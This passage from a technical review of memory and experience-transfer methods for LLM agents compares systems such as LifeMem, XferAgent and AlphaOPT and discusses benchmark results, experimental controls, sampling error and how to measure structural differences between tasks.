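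$$R = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \right\rVert$$

*R* is 1 if all the embeddings are identical and lower if they point in different directions. The system splits a group when it has more than 50 trajectories and *R* is below 0.95. People who inspected a sample of groups found that 91% of trajectories followed their group's main workflow.

For each new task, the agent receives the four most similar trajectories from the same environment, along with the rules of the groups those trajectories belong to. The rules can draw on several environments, but the commands in the trajectories always work in the current one.

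The experiments covered ten environments, including household simulations, online shopping and databases. The first two columns of results are overall averages, and the third is the average when tasks arrived in random order instead of grouped by type.

| Model | No memory | LifeMem | LifeMem, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.8 | 44.1 | 39.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.1 | 48.0 | 44.3 |
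| Qwen3-32B | 34.0 | 46.5 | Not reported |

For GPT-4o-mini, much of the improvement over ordinary trajectory retrieval seems to come from keeping environments separate. Synapse, which can retrieve trajectories from any environment, averaged 39.2, while LifeMem averaged 42.8 with trajectories alone and 44.1 with trajectories and rules. The rules also helped when the library contained no experience of the tested task. On FEVER, where an agent checks factual claims using Wikipedia, the rules alone raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 40% to 47%. Adding trajectories from a question-answering task that uses the same Wikipedia tools raised it to 49%. Synapse retrieved trajectories that used a different set of commands and scored 38%.

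But a record from the right environment can still be unsuitable. On MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 45 of 48 tasks without memory and 31 with LifeMem. On ToolQA, which asks questions about a database, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 73.5% to 68.8% with LifeMem. LifeMem describes no way for the agent to act without retrieved experience, and its FEVER prompt makes it "MANDATORY" to follow the rules as closely as possible.

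The grouping may also be too coarse to prevent the mistakes that Hu and colleagues found. The prompt instructs the model to prefer widening an existing group to creating a new one, and ALFWorld's trajectories ended up in relatively few, broad groups. Placing and cleaning trajectories could therefore share a group. Their texts are also similar, so *R* may stay high even though one workflow has an extra step.

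### Comparing the four systems

The systems differ in the information they need in advance and in how much overhead they add to each task. Gu and colleagues and *STRATA* measured this overhead against an agent without memory, while LifeMem's figure is relative to Synapse.

| System | Knowledge needed in advance | Cost per task | Can it decline to use memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbodiExp | Requirements and outcome of each entry, which a model writes from past attempts | 2.4 times the model calls and twice the tokens, but 14% fewer actions | Yes, at each planning step |
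| STRATA | Tags for each record, and a list of opposite operations | 1.9 times the input tokens and 12% more time, but 11% fewer actions | Yes, if every record scores below 0.35 |
| MATE | Replacements for outdated commands, and the type of task | About 1,600 tokens of memory, with no extra model calls to adapt it | No |
| LifeMem | The environment of each trajectory and task | About 300 more tokens in the first prompt than Synapse | No |

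EmbodiExp costs the most per task and is the only one of the four that compares a lesson's requirements with the current situation. STRATA's option to decline is much weaker, because a misleading record often resembles the task closely enough to pass the threshold. MATE is cheap to run, but someone has to supply a correct list of replacements. LifeMem needs the least specific knowledge, and building its library costs about $1 per 1,000 trajectories.

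Suppose the task is "put a clean bowl on the fridge" and the library contains records of placing a bowl without washing it. STRATA would give no warning, because the two tasks are not opposites. MATE would update the commands without adding the washing step. LifeMem could still retrieve those records, because they come from the same environment.

EmbodiExp has a better chance because it searches for help with the current subgoal. If the model identifies washing as the next subgoal, the placing entry is less likely to rank first, and an entry about washing from another task could provide the missing guidance. If the model skips straight to placing the bowl, the placing entry may pass its check, since the agent is holding the bowl. EmbodiExp therefore still depends on the model recognising that the task has a different structure.

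### When to use no memory

Declining to use memory gives up the benefit of suitable experience as well as avoiding harm. Let *p* be the probability that a retrieved record suits the task, *G* the average gain if it does, and *L* the average loss if it doesn't. Using the record raises the expected score only if

$$pG > (1-p)L$$

In the find-living tasks, a mistake that drops the score from a full 100 to −100 loses 200 points. If suitable records added 20 points on average, the agent should use a record only when it is more than 91% likely to suit the task. Where a mistake only wastes a few moves, a much lower probability is enough.

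In *CAVE-Mem* (Li, 2026), a question-answering agent does not apply lessons by default. It first searches its records and answers without using lessons from past searches. A lesson may change that answer only if it passes four checks. It must suit the kind of text in memory and the kind of answer the question asks for, the change must stay within the retrieved evidence, and lessons of its type must have helped on average in tests that excluded the current material. A lesson that favours short answers may pass for a "where" question but fail for a "why" question, because shortening could remove part of the reason.

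On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about long stories, the system changed only 16 of 300 answers. The average score for word overlap with the correct answers rose from 38.73 to 39.37. If the other 284 scores stayed the same, the changed answers gained 12 points on average. With the same model, the system scored 60.35 on long conversations, compared with 54.50 for the best rival.

An agent in a kitchen may be unable to undo its first actions, unlike a question-answering agent, which can keep its first answer at no risk. The kitchen agent therefore has to decide while it works whether to use memory. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) assigns this decision to a separate memory agent, which can issue a short reminder before the next action or stay silent. Across three domains of a customer-service benchmark, this did better on average than showing the acting agent the whole memory at every step.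 The reminders concern things the agent saw earlier in the same task, so the result provides little evidence about lessons from other tasks.

*PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter that can be added to existing memory systems. For each retrieved item, a model decides whether to keep the details, reduce them to a general pattern, or ignore the item. The paper tests the filter with three memory systems on coding and tool-use tasks, after histories in which most earlier tasks were helpful or most were interfering.

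The filter reduced forgetting in all 12 combinations, by between 0.5 and 16.8 percentage points. Forgetting means how far an agent's score on a repeated task falls below its score after a few helpful tasks. Less forgetting alone is weak evidence that the filter selects well, because an agent that ignored all its memory would also show almost no forgetting. But the filter also improved success on the repeated task, compared with the first attempt, in ten of the 12 combinations, so it was letting useful experience through.

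Average performance over all tasks rose in eight combinations and fell in four. Two of the falls were no more than 0.1 points. The other two, of 2.2 and 3.3 points, were both for AutoSkill on coding tasks. AutoSkill had scored highest on those tasks without the filter and already beat the same model without memory. In a library like that, there is less harm for a filter to prevent, and it could remove more useful advice.

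## Measuring generalisation to new kinds of problem

A memory system can raise an agent's score even if none of its lessons generalise. The test tasks may closely resemble tasks in the library, the agent may have had extra attempts, or the extra text may have helped regardless of its content.

To rule these out, a test has to hold fixed the model, the program around it, the test tasks, the number of attempts and the amount of text the agent reads. It should change only the library, and in particular how the tasks behind the stored experience relate to the test tasks. Let $S_T(L)$ be the success rate on test tasks $T$ with library $L$. The gain from experience with a different kind of task is

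$$S_T(L_{\text{other}}) - S_T(\varnothing)$$

where $\varnothing$ is an empty library. The further gain from experience with the same kind of task is

$$S_T(L_{\text{same}}) - S_T(L_{\text{other}})$$

Many studies report only $S_T(L_{\text{same}}) - S_T(\varnothing)$, which measures how well an agent reuses familiar experience. The forward transfer results of Hu and colleagues do not measure generalisation to new kinds of problem, because their agents always had experience of the tested family too.

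### Easy-to-hard splits

Official test sets are often a poor test of generalisation to new kinds of problem. ALFWorld's test tasks belong to the same six types as its training tasks, and ScienceWorld's training and test tasks cover the same topics. Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B on examples from a scripted expert. When they trained it on all six ALFWorld types, it solved 94.1% of the official test tasks, more than the expert (89.6%). When they trained it only on the easy types, it solved 21.3% of tasks of the hard types, such as heating an object.

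They compared this with two uses of retrieval. In one, the fine-tuned model received two past trajectories when it attempted a task. In the other, its context also included retrieved trajectories during training, so it could learn to use them. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld in per cent.

| Model | Fine-tuned, easy tasks | Fine-tuned, hard tasks | With retrieval added, hard tasks | Trained with retrieval, hard tasks |
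|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 98.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 61.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 86.3 | 21.3 | 70.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 98.6 | 23.0 | 68.9 | 91.8 |

Ministral solved none of the hard tasks before fine-tuning and about a third of them after training on easy tasks, so the training did transfer to some hard tasks. Ferraz and colleagues nevertheless describe the drop in success from easy to hard tasks as a collapse. On ScienceWorld, training with retrieval raised success on hard tasks to between 29.7% and 42.2% for three of the four models and left Gemma at about 6%.

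The retrieval columns show that a model can learn to use suitable examples of an unfamiliar task. They don't measure transfer between kinds of task, because although the model wasn't trained on hard tasks, its library held expert trajectories of other hard tasks.

Testing whether experience itself transfers requires a library of only easy tasks, as in the comparison of easy and hard libraries described earlier. Ferraz and colleagues ran that comparison with Ministral before fine-tuning and varied the number of retrieved trajectories.

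| Hard tasks and library | No memory | One trajectory | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, easy library | 0.0 | 5.5 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| ALFWorld, hard library | 0.0 | 33.9 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| ScienceWorld, easy library | 5.1 | 10.2 | 12.2 | 17.7 |
| ScienceWorld, hard library | 5.1 | 18.0 | 15.4 | 13.0 |

On ALFWorld, easy experience helped a little, but adding more of it did not close the gap. On ScienceWorld, four easy trajectories gave slightly better results than four hard ones, possibly because the hard group includes tasks as different as mixing paint, building circuits and breeding plants, so a hard trajectory may have less in common with a new hard task than the shared label suggests. The split sorts tasks by difficulty and type, which is only a rough guide to their structure.

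The Ministral variant trained with retrieval remained the strongest on hard ALFWorld tasks even when its library held only easy ones. It lost its advantage over the ordinary fine-tuned model when the library was empty, so the advantage came from what it retrieved.

### Memory moved between environments

A larger change is to collect experience in one environment and use it in another. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) first measured how much memory helped Qwen3.5-9B within each of four environments. The agent received tasks one at a time and made 16 attempts at each, and only these attempts counted towards its score. It could then store the raw trajectories and their outcomes for later tasks, when it read as many of them as fitted.

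| Environment | Tasks | No memory | Memory from earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, one code repository | 22 | 13.4% | 33.4% |
| AppWorld, file management | 21 | 57.7% | 78.2% |
| ScienceWorld, measurement | 22 | 15.6% | 53.2% |
| BIRD-Critic, one financial database | 44 | 28.5% | 32.7% |

These are averages over five task orders, with the storage rule that worked best overall. The researchers then took the final memories from agents that had also updated their weights and gave each memory to the original model in the other environments. With both storage rules they tested, memory from each of the other three environments raised success on SWE-bench and lowered it on AppWorld.

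Memory from AppWorld can improve an agent's performance there by 20 points, while memory from other environments can harm it. A within-environment test would not have shown the harm. But the transfer test used a single task order, and the six comparisons for each target reused the same few tasks and only two baseline runs. Their agreement in direction is therefore weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

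Mirtaheri and colleagues don't identify the cause. One possibility is that the SWE-bench agent often ran out of turns without submitting anything, and any record of a completed task might have encouraged it to finish. The AppWorld agent already solved more than half its tasks, so unsuitable examples could make it fail tasks it would otherwise have solved. Moving memory between benchmarks changes the commands, topic and task structure at once, so it's unclear from the result which change did the harm. Kim and colleagues' libraries, which excluded the tested benchmark, have the same limitation.

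### Mismatched and outdated histories

Experimenters can learn more about causes by changing one relation between past and present tasks at a time. *MemTransfer* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) did this in a simulated warehouse, where an agent that sees through a camera has to find items in 100 navigation cases. Some cases require it to visit several places in order or return to its start. A planner supplied successful demonstrations of every case, and the same vision-language model, with fixed weights, made all the decisions.

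The baseline agent remembers only its last six steps. The others also receive past experience in one of several forms. "Full context" is the recorded actions with selected images. "Episodic" memory finds the stored image most like the current view and returns the actions that followed it. The "summary" is a text about item locations, landmarks and routes. "Semantic" memory is general advice on navigation and is the closest to a library of insights.

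| Memory | Original start, one demonstration | New start, one | New start, four | New start, four, route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last six steps only | 15.2% | 22.3% | 22.3% | 10.0% |
| Full context | 95.3% | 46.7% | 48.0% | 28.0% |
| Episodic | 100.0% | 51.7% | 66.0% | 37.0% |
| Summary | 43.0% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 17.3% |
| Semantic | 15.0% | 19.7% | 17.0% | 4.3% |

Episodic memory achieves its perfect score because the agent replays a recorded route from its original starting point. When the agent received the retrieved images without the actions, its success rate from the same starting point was 49%. Changing the starting point cut the success rate of both methods that supply recorded actions by about half.

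The summary seems unaffected by the new start, but the baseline agent did better from it, so the summary's benefit over the baseline fell from 27.8 to 22.0 points. This drop would not have shown up if the baseline had been measured only once.

Tang and colleagues avoided the problem in a second experiment by keeping the test fixed and moving the start of the demonstration, so the baseline is 15.2% in every column.

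| Memory | Same start | Opposite heading | Nearby start | Distant start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 95.3% | 83.0% | 77.7% | 33.7% |
| Episodic | 100.0% | 96.3% | 90.0% | 43.0% |
| Summary | 43.0% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 45.7% |
| Semantic | 15.0% | 10.0% | 24.0% | 25.0% |

Blocking a route tests how agents handle outdated experience. It made the task harder for all agents. The baseline agent's success fell by 12.3 points, and success with the summary fell by 14.3 points more than the baseline's. Agents with the summary tried to enter a blocked passage in 80% of cases and completed only 15% of those cases. The summary therefore works much better when the start changes than when the map changes.

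General advice did not solve either problem. With four demonstrations per case, semantic memory scored below the baseline on both open and blocked routes. However, the researchers wrote each semantic document only once per condition, so a poor document could explain some of the shortfall.

They also replaced two of the four relevant demonstrations with histories from other tasks, which lowered success with full context and episodic memory. This swap removed useful experience as well as adding distractions. Testing a third library with only the two remaining relevant demonstrations would separate these effects.

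Every test case had a demonstration with the same targets in the same building, so not even the hardest condition tested a new kind of problem. The study used only one model and one warehouse. It is useful because it identifies which mismatch each form of memory can tolerate.

### Experience from other agents

An agent may also inherit lessons from agents that did other work or used other tools. In *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026), each agent keeps its own library of lessons and contributes to a shared one. Before sharing a lesson, the system removes the original task, the answer and the full trajectory. It selects lessons by relevance and by how other agents fared after reading them, and it supplies nothing if no lesson scores highly enough.

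The main test used 301 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, documents and tools. The libraries came from 165 other GAIA questions, divided by difficulty among three agents. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Memory | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.57 | 48.17 |
| AgentKB | 28.90 | 46.51 |
| ReasoningBank | 26.91 | 46.18 |
| ExpGraph | 27.24 | 47.51 |
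| Mem0 | 25.91 | 44.85 |
| LightMem | 21.59 | 41.86 |
| XferAgent | 29.57 | 52.16 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, all five rival methods scored below the no-memory baseline, an agent with no library. ExpGraph answered two fewer questions than this agent, but without the baseline it would have ranked second and seemed to work well.

Another experiment in the paper gives an idea of how much these scores vary by chance. Li and colleagues changed several settings on 45 GAIA questions. In five of the configurations the changes had no effect on which experience the agent received, but it still answered between 21 and 26 questions correctly. The standard deviation of these five results is 1.9 questions, or 4.2 percentage points. If the variation shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the difference between two runs on 301 questions has a standard deviation of about

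$$\sqrt{2} \times 4.2 \times \sqrt{45/301} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

XferAgent's lead of 4.0 points over no memory is 1.7 times this figure, and LightMem's deficit of 6.3 points is 2.7 times it. ExpGraph's deficit of 0.7 points is well within the noise. If memory made no difference, the baseline would still beat all five rivals by chance one time in six. The result is therefore good evidence that the rivals brought no clear benefit, but not that each did harm.

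Shared experience seems to have mattered more than the agent's own. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 50.83% with only the shared library and 46.84% with only its own. Li and colleagues conclude that the agent's own experience contributed more, but their figures don't support this.

In the GAIA test, the library and the test questions still come from one benchmark. A further experiment mixed two agent frameworks and tested one agent on 60 held-out questions. The agent's average accuracy rose from 40.4% with two contributing agents to 55.0% with eight. Each contributor added experience from 20 questions, so the gain may come from the extra experience rather than the variety of agents.

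### The necessary controls

The four designs leave different explanations open. Five controls would exclude most of them.

| Control | Explanation that it excludes |
|---|---|
| No-memory baseline with the same number of attempts | The model could do the tasks anyway |
| Raw trajectories from the same tasks | The experience helped, but distilling it into insights did not |
| Irrelevant memory of equal length | Any text in that position would have had the same effect |
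| Repeated runs, with different task orders | The result was luck |
| A check for shared seed problems | The test tasks are variants of tasks in the library |

Giving agents different numbers of attempts can distort a comparison between them. XferAgent's cumulative score on 165 GAIA questions rose from 56.4% to 74.6% over three passes. This score counts a question as solved if the agent has answered it correctly in any pass so far. The no-memory agent scored 52.1% but had only one pass, and three passes would also have raised its score.

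Raw trajectories are a strong baseline. In a table that Ferraz and colleagues compiled for Qwen 2.5-7B on ALFWorld, simple retrieval of trajectories reached 83.6%, while five more elaborate memory systems scored between 33.6% and 42.7%. The gap is weak evidence about the designs, because the other scores came from different papers and the simple method had an expert's trajectories. A fair test would give both methods the same source tasks.

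With an irrelevant memory, experimenters can split the total effect into two parts:

$$S(\text{relevant}) - S(\text{none}) = [S(\text{relevant}) - S(\text{irrelevant})] + [S(\text{irrelevant}) - S(\text{none})]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the content, and the second is the effect of having extra text. *VibeMemBench* (2026) applied this control to coding agents by replacing their stored experience with a few sentences about dumplings, the weather and a cat. Over 444 runs per model, three models' success rates were 0.7 to 3.4 points lower than without memory, but these differences could be due to chance. Extra text alone therefore did not produce the gains seen with real experience, although the passage differed in length from the real memories.

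Making controls equal in length takes more than setting the same token limit. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* capped two of its controls at 2,048 tokens, but they averaged about 2,000 and 1,500 because the trajectories were packed differently.

Irrelevant memory can also do harm. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) replaced part of an agent's notes with invented, irrelevant facts and kept the format, position and length the same. The agent made more retrieval calls in all 20 runs, and 18% more than an agent without the notes. A system could therefore do better than an agent with irrelevant memory and still do worse than one with no memory, so a study needs to compare it with both.

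The irrelevant condition also shows how often a memory seems to help by chance. Yang and colleagues found that a stored page improved the result in 36.0% of cases when it contained the answer. Matched pages without the answer improved it in 6.8% of cases, and pages paired with random questions in 9.4%. A study that counted every improvement as transfer would include the improvements from these last two groups.

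Repeated runs should vary the order of tasks as well as the model's random choices. In one of Mirtaheri and colleagues' ScienceWorld setups, an agent with memory scored from 24.4% to 57.1% over five runs with different task orders. Without memory, the range was 13.4% to 17.6%. Early experience shapes what the agent reads later, so an unlucky start can affect the whole run.

Kong and colleagues note that many optimisation benchmarks were built from a few seed problems, so a random split can put variants of the same problem in both the training and test sets. AppWorld's 21 file-management tasks consist of seven templates with three variants each, so whatever the order, the agent has already seen the template in 14 of the tasks. This may explain some of the 20-point gain on AppWorld. A stricter test would keep all variants of a template on the same side of the split.

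### Averages and sampling error

Even with good controls, a summary figure can hide how a system did on the newest problems. AlphaOPT solved 56.0% of the 92 problems in LogiOR and 93.5% of the 403 in OptiBench. Averaged by problem, its accuracy is

$$\frac{92 \times 56.0 + 403 \times 93.5}{92 + 403} = 86.5\%$$

and averaged by dataset it is

$$\frac{56.0 + 93.5}{2} = 74.8\%$$

OptiBench supplies 81% of the problems, so it dominates an average over all problems. Weighting the two datasets equally instead can reverse a ranking. In the latest results of Kong and colleagues, the retrained model LLMOPT scores 27.2% on LogiOR and 79.7% on OptiBench, while GPT-4o with a simple prompt scores 46.7% and 72.7%. LLMOPT is 2.0 points ahead when averaged over all problems but 6.2 points behind when the datasets are weighted equally.

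Readers can also combine the two averages to calculate the score on each dataset. When Kong and colleagues increased AlphaOPT's training set from 200 to 300 problems, its average rose from 85.09% to 85.21% by problem and from 69.22% to 72.12% by dataset. These averages imply that its score rose from about 44% to 51% on LogiOR but fell from about 94.5% to 93% on OptiBench, so "steady improvement" is a fair description of the averages but not of both datasets.

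Averaging by group gives small groups as much weight as large ones. In the experiment with two agent frameworks, GAIA's three difficulty levels count equally, although the hardest has only 13 of the 60 questions. Accuracy at that level rose from 15.4% to 30.8%, or from two correct answers to four. The two extra correct answers added 5.1 points to the average, about a third of the reported gain.

Small test sets also leave more room for chance. If LogiOR's 92 problems are a random sample of such problems, the standard error of AlphaOPT's accuracy is

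$$\sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{92}} = 0.052$$

or about 5 points. Without the refinement of conditions, AlphaOPT scored 48.9%, a drop of 7.1 points. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 7.3 points, so a drop of this size would be unremarkable even if refinement had no effect. A test would need about 400 problems for a 7-point difference to reach two standard errors.

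The two versions attempted the same problems, so a paired comparison, which uses only the problems where their results differed, could be more informative. Suppose seven problems were solved only with refinement and none only without it. If differences were equally likely to favour either version, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.016 (exact McNemar test). If the counts were 15 and 8, the net gain would be the same but the probability would be 0.21. The published totals are compatible with either case.

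Removing any of AlphaOPT's other main components also lowered its LogiOR score, by 7.1 to 10.3 points. Every drop is measured against the same score for the full system, so the drops don't independently confirm each other. If that score was high by chance, all the drops are overstated. Running the full system several times would reduce this risk, but would not remove the uncertainty from having only 92 problems.

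### New datasets and new structures

Kong and colleagues call LogiOR and OptiBench out-of-distribution because AlphaOPT did not learn from either dataset. The label describes only where the problems came from. A new dataset may have different stories, numbers and authors but the same structure, requiring the same variables and constraints as the problems AlphaOPT learned from.

OptiBench may be such a case. It covers the same three broad formulation types as the training dataset NLP4LP: linear problems, linear problems with some whole-number variables, and nonlinear problems with some whole-number variables. AlphaOPT improved on plain GPT-4o by 20.8 points on OptiBench and 19.2 on held-out problems from NLP4LP, but by only 9.3 on LogiOR. This pattern is consistent with OptiBench being structurally close to the training problems and LogiOR being further away, though differences in difficulty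 could also explain it.

Problems of the same type can still differ in structure. Packing problems with one limit and those with two are both integer linear programs, but the difference between them is enough to make the learned rule fail. Structure can also differ within a single dataset, as it does between the placing and cleaning tasks in ALFWorld.

Kong and colleagues also tested AlphaOPT on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. The system built a new library from 114 HumanEval tasks, and its success on 50 other tasks rose from 24.7% to 52.0%. This shows that the learning method works for ordinary programming, but not that insights about optimisation transfer to it.

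To separate these cases, researchers need a measure of structural distance. It could start from the elements that a correct solution requires. If $R(s)$ is this set for the source task and $R(t)$ for the new task, then

$$\text{missing} = R(t) \setminus R(s), \qquad \text{surplus} = R(s) \setminus R(t)$$

Missing elements are those the new task needs and the old one did not. Surplus elements are those only the old task needed.

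| Source task | New task | Missing | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on the fridge | Put a cup on the fridge | None | None |
| Put a bowl on the fridge | Put a clean bowl on the fridge | Washing | None |
| Put a clean bowl on the fridge | Put a bowl on the fridge | None | Washing |
| Put a clean bowl on the fridge | Put a hot bowl on the fridge | Heating | Washing |
| Pack under a weight limit | Pack under weight and volume limits | Volume limit | None |

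The measure has to keep missing steps separate from surplus steps, because a missing step usually does more harm in a household task. A single symmetrical distance would give the same value to going from placing to cleaning as to going from cleaning to placing.

As well as sets, the measure would have to record the order of the steps and which quantities each constraint connects. For example, two network problems can both have capacities and flows but differ in whether one source supplies one destination or many. The measure should rely on solutions, since comparing only the descriptions would bring back the bias towards shared wording. One problem can have several correct formulations, so the measure would need to compare the closest pair of formulations from the two problems.

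The effect of a given distance also depends on the insight. For example, a missing washing step makes only one of the three bowl insights wrong. Researchers would therefore have to record which elements each insight depends on. They would also have to record whether the change alters the correct answer, because adding a limit sometimes leaves the answer unchanged.

Experimenters should score the surface similarity between tasks separately from their structural similarity. They could then test an agent on tasks that are worded like the stored ones but differ in structure, and on tasks that are worded differently but share their structure. Success on the first group would show that the agent avoids over-generalising, and success on the second would show that it avoids under-generalising.

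Tang and colleagues already measure how similar routes are by the segments they share. Nearby demonstrations share at least half of the original route's segments, and distant ones share at most half. Episodic memory's success rate fell from 90% for nearby demonstrations to 43% for distant ones, a drop that an average over all starting points would hide.
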